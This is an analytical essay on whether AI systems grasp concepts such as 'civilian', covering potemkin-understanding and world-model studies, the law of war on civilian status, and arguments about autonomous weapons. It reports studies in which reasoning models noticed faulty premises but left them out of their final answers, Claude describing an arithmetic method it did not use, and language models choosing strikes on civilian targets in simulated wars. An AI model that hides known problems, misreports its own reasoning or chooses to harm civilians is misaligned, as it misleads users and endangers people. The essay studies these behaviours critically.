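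The researchers report a potemkin rate of 0.62 on this test. They call it a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, undoes the doubling here as well, which reduces the 0.62 to 31% and the average rate of self-contradiction from 0.22 to 11%. The rate is a lower bound only if every mistake, in answering or in marking, comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a tired examiner can make mistakes about concepts they understand.

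According to the same post, the reasoning models were more coherent but not clearly better at using the concepts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself in 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, but it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3.

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so GPT-6 Astra may have different potemkin rates. *RPCBench* (2026) found a related gap when it tested whether models that give recommendations object to a faulty premise in the request. Seven reasoning models produced 31,172 responses. The models detected the faulty premise in their reasoning in about 24,600 of these, but did not mention the problem in the final answer in 6,625 of those (27%). Leaving something out is different from misusing a concept, and training that rewards agreeable answers could explain part of the result. Still,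 users who read only the final answer would not see the objection.

### Othello, taxis and the map inside

Some researchers have looked for the subject matter inside the network instead of relying on what models write. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The network received only lists of moves and never a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to work out the state of the board from the numbers inside the network, and the probe did this accurately. When they altered those numbers to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it.

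This is good evidence that training a network to predict sequences can teach it about the thing the sequences describe, but it doesn't show how much the network learns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can pass the usual tests with very little knowledge of the game. Its example is Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where the players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

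Researchers tested Othello networks by looking further ahead than the next move. If two openings lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should find continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other. A network trained on computer-generated games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games did badly on both, though older tests had shown little difference between the two networks, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. Champions avoid most legal moves, so their games may contain too little evidence of what the rules allow.

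The same team trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked least likely, only 6% of its routes remained valid. They also drew the street map implied by the routes of another network, trained on random routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

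Language models showed a similar weakness on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every three-person puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, the models usually gave different answers about what could be added to each.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random wanderings and found that it contained a faithful map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used this information, they took 200 situations with the taxi one move from its destination. In each, they subtracted the internal pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move away, that required a different turn. The network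 chose the turn that was right for the new intersection in 93% of cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network's routes implied such a strange city because the network has the map but sometimes loses track of the current intersection. It packs the patterns for thousands of intersections into a small space, so they overlap. When a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and a wrong one may become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. When the researchers boosted the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3% on a test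 with long trips. On a test with forced detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

This defence of that one network is convincing, though more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even with help. The defence doesn't extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes or slight variations of them. In those, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections. One of these two found the shortest route for 97% of new trips despite having the poorest map, so testing it only on ordinary trips would not have revealed the problem.

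### Good and bad mechanisms side by side

A taxi network handles only turns, but researchers have also traced how language models produce individual answers. Queloz and Beckmann draw on this work to argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's output at the same time, which they call polyphony.

Some of the mechanisms in language models look like the reasoning one would hope for from a doctor. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". A model could give this answer by association, if those words often appear near the words in the prompt. The researchers estimated which internal features (patterns of activity that go with a particular subject) had activated which others. The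 estimated path to the answer included a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When they suppressed this feature, the answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits another possible diagnosis, a bile-duct disorder.

Claude does less well at explaining its own arithmetic. When it adds 36 and 59, one pathway uses remembered sums to estimate that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the correct method taught in school but not the one it used.

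In other cases, one mechanism in a model produces the right answer but another overrides it. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a procedure) that correctly determines whether a syllogism is valid from its form alone. Other mechanisms in the same model respond to how believable the statements are, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions" than one of the same form about apples and fruit.

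Queloz and Beckmann think GPT-4o's failed poem may be another case of this. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so on their reading it had some understanding of rhyme, but whatever produced those answers didn't control the line it wrote. This is plausible, and it explains more than calling the understanding an illusion. But nobody has traced what happened inside GPT-4o as it wrote the poem, and Queloz and Beckmann point out that its behaviour can't show whether the right mechanism was missing, inactive or overridden. Most of the mechanisms that researchers have traced also come from relatively small models.

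Even a clearly identified feature is only limited evidence that a model grasps a concept. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and strengthening the feature changes what the model writes. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) treats this as evidence that the model recognises the bridge and uses that recognition in conditions like those tested, but not that it can draw every inference about the bridge. Similarly, a feature for "civilian" would not show whether the model could work out what follows when a civilian picks up a rifle.

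### From a correct definition to correct use

How much does a correct definition raise the odds that a model can use the concept? The potemkin study allows a rough answer. Suppose that the models could properly use only half of the concepts they tried to define. They failed to define 5.8% of them. Even if all those failures were among the concepts they couldn't use, they still defined 44.2 of the other 50 in every hundred, or 88%. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a model can use the concept by at most

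1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.13

A language model's ability to define a concept is weak evidence that it grasps the concept, about as weak as the evidence from a friendly chat about the news. One likely reason is that the mechanisms that reproduce a definition may differ from those that determine which cases fit it.

A wrong definition is stronger evidence that a model lacks a concept than a wrong use is, since a model that can use a concept will rarely fail to define it. A wrong use is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. A student who writes "soft" to rhyme with "out" probably can't hear rhymes, but GPT-4o made this mistake and could detect it in its own line. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs the poem, but it matters to engineers who want to repair the model. If the mechanism is missing, the model needs more basic training, whereas if it is present but overridden, the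 model may need only further adjustment.

None of this implies that current models use most concepts badly. A model that solves nearly all the problems on a physics test is using "momentum" correctly, however it would define the word. But to find out whether a model can apply "civilian", one would have to ask it to classify people, including unusual cases, rather than define the term.

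## What "civilian" means in the law of war

Anyone who tests a model on the word "civilian" needs to know the right answers first. For wars between states, most of those answers come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 48 contains the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants, which applies at all times. Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as people who neither belong to the armed forces nor take part in a levée en masse, in which inhabitants spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches. The definition doesn't mention clothes or weapons. According to the interpretive guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), regular soldiers are not civilians until they leave active duty, whatever their function. An army cook is therefore a lawful target,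 but a civilian who cooks for the same soldiers is not.

Article 50 requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about her status. Article 51(3) forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

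So "civilian" doesn't mean "person whom nobody may attack". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that civilians who fight are still civilians, although soldiers may shoot at them while they do so. A captured soldier isn't a civilian, and nobody may attack him. Leaving aside special cases such as medics and chaplains, a person is a lawful target at a given moment only if

(she belongs to the armed forces **or** is taking a direct part in hostilities) **and** she is not hors de combat

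The 2016 robot's green and red boxes would have run these conditions together even if its network had recognised every civilian.

### States outside the treaty

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined either.

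These states must still follow customary law, the practices that states observe because they believe the law requires them. An ICRC study of customary law includes the definition of a civilian in wars between states, the loss of protection during direct participation, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Every Casualty's *Victim status* lists the study's rule on attacks against people hors de combat. In 2006, Israel's High Court accepted that Article 51(3), including the words "for such time", is customary law.

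The first edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians when their status is in doubt (Lieber Institute, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, 2023). Another commentary from the institute, which is part of West Point, the US military academy, quotes the department's argument that such a rule could put civilians in more danger, because defenders might stop separating their forces from civilians and fighters without uniforms might exploit the presumption.

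In July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its position. Its revised manual tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, said in the announcement that the update made the law's requirements clearer. In a third commentary for the Lieber Institute, a lawyer who has advised on targets objected that some doubt almost always exists and that the manual doesn't state how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

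In the herding district, 20 fighters and 180 herders carry rifles. Suppose that 2,000 people live there and that every fighter is armed. Carrying a rifle then "indicates" a fighter in the sense that it raises the probability from 1% to 10%, but hardly anyone would defend an attack at 10%. It is harder to say whether 60% or 90% would be enough. The ICRC says the standard should reflect the certainty a commander can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to civilians or her own troops. That seems sensible, but it means that two careful commanders could treat the same person differently.

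### Taking a direct part in hostilities

The treaties don't define direct participation. The ICRC discussed it with 40 to 50 legal experts at each of five meetings between 2003 and 2008, then published its own interpretation, which binds no state. It counts an act as direct participation only if the act meets all three of these criteria:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
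2. **Direct causation.** The act causes this harm in one step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The design of the act is to support one side by harming another.

Tapping the enemy high command's telephones meets the first criterion even though it injures nobody, but refusing to act as an informer does not. Planting a roadside bomb meets the second criterion, but assembling one in a workshop does not. A lookout at an ambush also meets the second criterion, even if the ambush would have succeeded without her. People who block a road to cover insurgents' retreat meet the third criterion, but refugees who block the same road do not, even if they hold up a convoy.

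The third criterion concerns the purpose of the act, which soldiers have to infer from circumstances they can verify. Private motives usually don't matter, so a civilian whom insurgents force to fight may still lose protection.

The treaties that govern civil wars use the word "civilian" without defining it. If every rebel fighter were a civilian, government soldiers could attack him only during specific hostile acts, while he could attack them at any time. The ICRC therefore holds that someone stops being a civilian when he takes on a continuous combat function, a lasting role in an armed group that involves direct participation in hostilities. A trained recruit can have this function before his first attack. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight.

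This creates another imbalance, since the army's cook is a lawful target and the rebels' cook isn't. The ICRC defends this test by arguing that armed groups rarely have enlistment papers or consistent uniforms, and that looser tests, such as family ties, would lead to mistakes and abuse. That is a good reason for caution, though a government soldier might still think the rule is unfair.

Lawyers have also criticized the phrase "one causal step". According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026), Schmitt argued in 2010 that the phrase was too vague even for traditional cases. He would have included some acts operationally essential to other people's attacks. The ICRC's own experts disagreed about bomb-makers, because some thought assembling an improvised bomb could be preparation for a particular attack.

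### Five cases

A herder with a rifle is a civilian unless he belongs to an armed force or has a combat function in an armed group. Carrying the rifle to guard his goats meets none of the three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. If he fires at soldiers who have come to loot and murder, he is defending himself and keeps his protection. The ICRC points out that the opposite rule would be absurd, because the soldiers' unlawful attack would make him a lawful target. If he fires at soldiers to help the insurgents, he is participating directly in hostilities. A video that begins with his first shot might look the same in both cases.

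A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, according to the ICRC, because the delivery is an integral part of the fighting there. If he drives the same load from a factory to a port, he isn't. Soldiers may attack the truck on either trip, but on the trip to the port they have to count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. What the driver knows can matter too. The ICRC says a driver who doesn't know his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection, and the same presumably applies to someone who thinks his crates of shells contain tinned food.

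Lawyers disagree most about the man who farms by day and fights at night. The ICRC's view is that if he fights only now and then, he loses protection when he sets out for an attack and regains it once he has, for example, hidden his weapon and gone back to other activities. Critics call this a revolving door, but the ICRC considers it "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, because nobody can reliably predict whether he will fight again. However, if he has a continuous combat function, soldiers may attack him even while he is farming.

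Israel's High Court took a different view from the ICRC on civilians who join what the court called a terrorist organisation and commit a series of attacks. It held that they have no immunity during short rests between attacks, since such a rest is "nothing other than preparation for the next hostility". The two approaches may often give the same result, because the ICRC accepts repeated fighting for a group as possible evidence of a combat function, though it doesn't specify how much fighting is enough.

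A soldier too badly wounded to fight is still a combatant, but he is hors de combat. Article 41 protects him only if the wound leaves him unable to defend himself and he doesn't commit a hostile act or try to escape, so a soldier with a broken leg who keeps firing may still be attacked. The article also protects someone whom the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, even if the attacker didn't. Unlike Article 50, it contains no explicit rule for cases of doubt.

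The last case is a civilian who uses an AI agent to attack the network of a company that supplies the enemy's army. Saito and colleagues think that he takes a direct part in hostilities if he approves each step before the agent carries it out. But if he only gives it a goal and leaves, the agent may spend hours or days finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and choosing when to attack. Saito and colleagues argue that the harm is then many steps away from anything he did. He also isn't an integral part of a coordinated operation, because nobody else is involved and there was no specific plan when he started the agent. The ICRC's test would therefore put him with weapons researchers and financiers, whom nobody may attack. Saito and colleagues consider this a flaw in the test, since he deliberately set out to harm a military target.

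One could compare the agent to a mine, which also goes off long after the person who laid it has left. The ICRC still treats laying a mine as direct participation. Saito and colleagues answer that whoever lays a mine has already fixed how it will act, while the agent makes its own plan. That difference is real, but their point about the missing plan is weaker, because the ICRC counts loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack as direct participation even if the target will be chosen only during the operation. In that example, though, people presumably make the later choices. A court might decide that the agent is simply the man's weapon, but it would still have to decide when his participation ended. For network attacks, the ICRC limits participation to the execution and closely connected preparation. If launching the agent is his whole act, he could regain protection hours before the damage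 occurs.

Saito and colleagues found no documented case of volunteers in the war between Russia and Ukraine using such a system. They propose grading instructions by how much they specify in advance, from an order that names the computer, the method and the time to one that states only an aim.

The table lists the facts that an observer would need in each case.

| Person | What an observer must know | What a camera could show |
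| --- | --- | --- |
| Herder with a rifle | Whether he belongs to an armed force or group; if he fires, at whom and for what purpose | The rifle, the goats and the shooting, but not his membership. His purpose may be clear if the video includes what happened before. |
| Ammunition driver | What the load is, which operation it is for, and whether he knows what he is carrying | The route and the unloading, but usually not the contents of closed crates, and not what he knows |
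| Farmer who fights at night | Whether he has a lasting combat function; if not, whether he is on his way to, in or returning from an attack | A man fetching or hiding a weapon. Weeks of video might support a guess about his function. |
| Wounded soldier | Whether he can defend himself, and whether he has stopped fighting and isn't trying to escape | Often most of this, although a man lying still may be unconscious or waiting to shoot |
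| Civilian with an AI agent | What he told it to do, what it is attacking, and whether he still directs it | A man typing. Computer logs would show far more. |

### Role, conduct, purpose and time

A person's status in war depends on his role in an organisation and on what he is doing, why, and when. Two people can therefore look exactly alike and differ in status, unlike two identical samples of a liquid, which a chemist can test for poison with the same result. Article 42 provides an unusually clear example. It forbids attacks on a man parachuting from an aircraft in distress but doesn't protect an airborne soldier, though the two may look the same as they descend.

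This puts a limit on what any observer can do with a picture alone. Suppose that all 200 armed people in the herding district look the same on camera. Whatever label an observer gives to one, she has to give to all. Her lowest possible error rate is

min(20, 180) / 200 = 10%

She reaches it by calling everyone a herder, so she misses all 20 fighters. No recogniser can improve on this figure, and a soldier watching the same screen has the same problem. The figure would change if the observer also had intercepted messages, a history of each person's movements or a report from the village. Some critics of autonomous weapons claim that no program could apply these rules even with such information.

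Article 44 also requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. If the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but permits camouflage. In a real war, the Marines could lawfully have hidden under their cardboard box, but they could not have dressed as herders to get close enough to kill someone.

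When fighters obey these rules, their uniforms and openly carried weapons help soldiers identify them. Otherwise, soldiers have to rely on other information. Experts told the ICRC that troops responding to an attack often know little about their attackers and judge them by their actions, so they generally use force only while the hostile acts last. Troops need solid intelligence about a man's function in an armed group to attack him as a member while he is hoeing.

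## The argument that a machine cannot tell who is a civilian

An army can pass intelligence about a man's role to a machine as easily as to a soldier. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that the machine still couldn't use it to work out who is a civilian. Suchman gave a full version of this argument in her 2016 briefing for the Geneva talks, drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro. It runs roughly as follows:

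1. The principle of distinction requires whoever selects the targets to tell lawful ones from everyone else.
2. Telling them apart takes judgement in the situation, because no rule can state in advance everything that will matter.
3. A machine can follow a rule only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for applying it.
4. Nobody can specify those conditions for "civilian", which the law mainly defines as someone who isn't a combatant.
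5. So no machine that selects human targets can comply with the principle.

Suchman's claim about judgement comes from her own field: she is an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and has written since the 1980s about how people follow plans and instructions. An order to fire only on people who attack a checkpoint, for example, leaves open whether a car that fails to brake is attacking. A longer order would only raise more questions, such as how fast the car must be going and on what sort of road. Such orders still work because soldiers fill in the rest from what they see and what they know about the place. Suchman calls this openness "strategic vagueness" and thinks general rules are useful because of it. The military calls the knowledge soldiers draw on "situational awareness", which covers the politics, culture and economy of a place as well as the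 enemy's forces.

She leaves out defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an uncrewed device, so her argument doesn't cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

In her summary, Suchman writes that the argument raises "serious doubts" about whether such weapons could be lawful, but in her last sentence she writes that they violate the law and that states should prohibit them. She reported that nobody had made progress in giving machines situational awareness. That was a good reason for doubt, but a lack of progress by 2016 can't show that a problem is unsolvable. She also cites Sharkey's 2008 work for the claim that human-level discrimination "would appear to be computationally intractable". In computer science, a problem is intractable if the computing it requires grows too fast for any practical machine as the problem gets larger. Showing this takes a mathematical proof,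 and Suchman doesn't offer one. Her case that machines can't tell who is a civilian therefore depends on what she says about rules and machines.

### Recognising without a definition

Suchman writes that we have no definition of a civilian that programmers could use to write a recognition algorithm. Asaro had already pointed out that the law of war is a mixture of treaties, other agreements and domestic laws, which is nothing like a specification for a program. Both are right, but nobody has written such a definition for dog breeds either. The classifier that Alblas and colleagues tested still named the breed correctly in most photographs.

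The step about specified conditions seems to confuse specifying a network's arithmetic with specifying the categories it recognises. Engineers specify all of the arithmetic, but the network learns to recognise poodles from training examples, without anyone specifying what makes a dog a poodle. Similarly, a cell-by-cell description of a soldier's brain might contain no definition of "civilian", but nobody would conclude that she can't recognise one.

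Suchman anticipated this reply in a footnote, where she cites Asaro and answers that learning programs still rely on "specified data formats" and can't take in whatever happens to matter. This was a fair description of recognisers. The gun detector of 2016 accepts a cut-out picture of a person, so if a villager tells the patrol that the man with the rifle is her cousin and is guarding the well, the patrol has no way to enter that. Her answer is much weaker against language models, because their format is written language, in which people can put almost anything they know. Her point still holds to the extent that somebody has to notice the fact and write it down before the weapon fires.

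I̶n practice the labels may be a bigger obstacle than the formats.

Anyone can see that a photograph shows a poodle, so labels for dogs are easy to produce and mostly right. But a person labelling a video of an armed man in the herding district has to know whether he belongs to the insurgents, and she can't see that in the video. Suppose the labellers mark all 200 armed people as fighters. A network that learns to copy them perfectly will have an error rate of zero on test videos labelled the same way, but it will be wrong about all 180 herders. Engineers could get better labels by finding out afterwards who people were, from prisoners, records or neighbours, though this would be slow and would leave out anyone who couldn't be traced.

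The computer scientist David Parnas described the general problem in the 1980s, when the United States was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. As Suchman recounts, he separated the question of whether a program follows its specification from the question of whether the specification suits the conditions the program will meet. Simulated tests can answer the first question. The second requires repeated trials in conditions close to real use, and nobody could stage a nuclear war to test the software. Suchman thinks that deadly weapons in general rule out such trials. This is less convincing for drones than for a missile shield, since both sides in Ukraine are already trying out autonomous drones in battle, though people on the ground suffer when those trials fail.

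### Context as text

The Red Cross made a more cautious version of the argument in November 2026, when states met in Geneva to discuss rules for these weapons. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, worries that an autonomous weapon won't be able to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (which spells her surname "Haines") quotes her as saying that the technology the Red Cross is seeing can't understand "the contextual signals" as a human does. Her claim is about present technology, so it could be false of a better machine. It also doesn't rule out that a machine could respond to the signals correctly without understanding them as a human does.

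Language models are the obvious candidates for progress in situational awareness. Someone can tell a model that men in this district carry rifles to guard their goats, and that one man has put his rifle down and raised his arms, and the model can discuss what follows. In 2016 no program could do this for any description it was given. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a report on a meeting of 21 states and 13 independent experts, said that software capable of the judgements the law requires was unlikely "in the foreseeable future". Software that can discuss those judgements arrived within about ten years. If situational awareness includes drawing conclusions from a described situation, Suchman's claim that there has been no progress is out of date.

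But her claim was about acting in a situation that nobody has described yet, and a description already contains much of the judgement. Someone who writes that the man has put down his rifle and raised his arms has chosen to report those two movements and leave out the dog, the smoke and the other men. A weapon would have to get from pixels to that sentence by itself, and vision-language models still miscount animals' legs when the number is unusual.

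Suchman put the burden of proof on the people who want to build these weapons and asked for more than general assertions about progress in AI. I̶t

 would take a test on people whose status investigators had established independently, filmed in places that were absent from the training data, to meet that standard. A model's fluent discussion of surrender doesn't meet it.

### Ninety simulated crises

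A machine might also know who the civilians are and attack them anyway. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models run six imaginary countries through a war that begins when one of them, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour. Each simulation covered 14 days of the war and used a single model for all six countries. Every day, each country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five were strikes on civilian targets, and five were strikes on targets with both uses, such as ports and power stations.

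Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The last two columns of the table show how often, on a given day, at least one country chose to strike a civilian target.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian target struck | Such strikes per simulation | Days 1–4 | Days 10–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
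| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0% | 12.7% |

Six countries with three actions a day can take at most 252 actions in 14 days, so even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 strikes are a little over 1% of the maximum. Gemini-2.5's strikes on civilian targets, about 27 in total, all fell in five of its 30 simulations, and the other two models also averaged about five strikes in each simulation that had any. Perhaps one country's attack on civilians made the others more likely to follow, since every country received a summary of what had happened so far.

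These rates don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall grants may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. All three models are also well behind current ones.

More importantly for Suchman's argument, the models didn't have to work out which targets were civilian. The list named the targets, including "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", and described a strike on the camp as "causing extensive civilian harm". The study therefore measures which targets the models chose when they were told what each one was. A filter that deleted five entries from the list would have reduced the breach rate to zero without understanding the word "civilian", but targets in a real town aren't labelled. The results don't support the claim that machines can't tell who is a civilian. They do suggest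 that a machine that could tell might still break the law, as soldiers have done when they knew they were shooting villagers.

### Who has to do the distinguishing

Suchman also assumes that a weapon that selects targets must itself be able to distinguish them. *Warfare* (2026) assumes the same when it says that nobody could use such a machine unless it were able to "understand context". But according to a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for the campaign group Article 36, states at the Geneva talks have broadly agreed that the law addresses people, and that people, not machines, must apply it. If that is right, the people who launch a weapon must direct the attack at a lawful target, and the weapon, like an artillery shell, is not legally required to understand "civilian".

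They can do this only if they know what the weapon will hit. Moyes's paper focuses on the target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. For a typical anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kg on its pressure plate. The designers intend the mine for soldiers, but most two-year-olds also weigh more than 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg, which rules out a person on foot but not a farmer's tractor. Other weapons use the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or the signature of a radar.

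A profile is a proxy, and the harm it does depends on what is nearby. Let T be everything that matches the profile, A everything in the area while the weapon is active, and L the lawful targets. The weapon endangers something it shouldn't only if

T ∩ A contains something outside L

Engineers can make T smaller with a more specific profile, though the weapon will then miss more of its intended targets. A commander can make A smaller by choosing where and for how long to use the weapon. If every vehicle in the area she chooses is an enemy tank, a weapon that homes in on hot engines does not need any concept of a civilian.

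The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Marco Sassòli reply to the critics that, where there are no civilians, an army can lawfully use a weapon that can't recognise them. This defeats the argument if it is meant to cover every possible use. The commander distinguishes civilians from military targets, and she relies on the weapon as the miners relied on the canary, because she knows what it responds to. According to the ICRC's report, armies already used most such weapons this way in 2014, mainly for defence, against objects rather than people, and in simple surroundings.

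In her footnotes, Suchman replies that the boundaries of combat zones are increasingly fluid. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit that deals with weapons, makes a similar point in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, where he warns that civilians can enter the area after the weapon has started work. How much this matters depends on time. If civilians wander in at random, once every 50 hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

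1 − e^(−t/50)

That is about 1% for a weapon that searches for half an hour and 38% for one that searches for a day. Article 36 therefore wants legal limits on where and for how long people may use any weapon with a target profile.

Clearing an area of civilians does nothing for soldiers who are hors de combat. As Gisel told AFP, in an interview that HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* carries, a combatant may surrender or be wounded between the moment someone activates a weapon and the moment it fires. The same can happen while a shell is in the air, but a shell lands within a minute or so, and a drone may search for much longer. I find no way around this

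 for a weapon whose profile fits any human body, since a man with his hands up still has one. The reply works best for weapons aimed at missiles, radars and tanks. Both the Red Cross and Article 36 want to prohibit those that target people.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that came down on a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Whether the attack respected the principle of distinction depends on what the people who selected the field knew about it. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, no one there could have saved themselves by surrendering.

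The other attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, Russian operators programmed a drone to fly to the area, and software on board reportedly chose what to hit. The account comes from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage. It doesn't establish whether the software mistook the petrol station for something else or whether the operators were content to have it hit. In either case, nobody had confined the drone to a place without civilians, which is what some of the experts in 2014 feared would happen. (Accounts of how autonomous these weapons are also conflict. WGCU's article says that people still control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza remotely.)

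### Programs that hold fire

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose giving machines a much easier task than identifying civilians. Their program would recognise only surrenders and protected signs, such as a red cross, and would stop the attack if it detected either. It would not need a definition of "civilian", and it could not add targets because it could only block attacks.

The number of people the program would save depends on how many of them show a sign. If 30% of the protected people in a weapon's path show one, and the program recognises 90% of the signs, it spares 27% of the people. The other 73% are as exposed as before. Most of them would be ordinary civilians, like the herder, who have no badge to wear.

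Signs can also mislead. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed, a soldier who trained as a military policeman, recalls entering Ukraine as a civilian in a vehicle that aid workers normally used, with a drone he intended to fly. He also describes how hard it is, on a narrow drone feed, to tell a medic from an infantryman carrying a stretcher. Medics may carry light weapons without losing their protection, while an infantryman doesn't gain protection by helping. The wounded man on the stretcher is protected either way. A program that held fire at every stretcher would correctly spare him, but it would also spare some soldiers it could lawfully attack. That seems a minor drawback, unless fighters learn to carry stretchers everywhere.

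Reed's worst example is a video, shown to him by another soldier, in which a drone struck men who were loading a casualty into a vehicle marked with the Red Cross. The attack looked intentional to him, so a better recogniser would not have helped unless it could overrule the pilot. Holland Michel (2024), in *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, asks whether weapons should be able to disobey orders. Scholz and Galliott's program raises the same question, because a safeguard that the pilot can switch off cannot protect medics from a pilot who wants to kill them.

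### Encoding the Geneva Conventions

A more ambitious proposal is to program the law into the weapon. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* quotes a 2026 report in The Economist, according to which experts believe it is "possible to actually encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons". The Week adds that such proposals are not under discussion in Geneva, and it names neither the experts nor their method. An older Economist leader, *Taming terminators*, said that the laws of war require judgements about context that are hard for machines to make.

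The two statements are compatible. A programmer could write the test for a lawful human target in one line, and the program would always follow it. But the program would also need facts about each person's role and conduct, and Suchman questions how a machine could get them.

The rule for cases of doubt would be harder to write. A recogniser produces a probability, so the programmer would have to choose a threshold below which the weapon holds fire. With a threshold of 90%, the weapon would spare every armed person in the herding district if it correctly estimated each one's chance of being a fighter at 10%. If it still estimated 95%, as in the region where it was trained, it would fire on all 200. Since the law gives no threshold, the programmer would be settling a question that states have left open. Lawyers could at least read and dispute the program's threshold, which they can't do with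 the one in a soldier's head.

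## When people credit a targeting system with judgement

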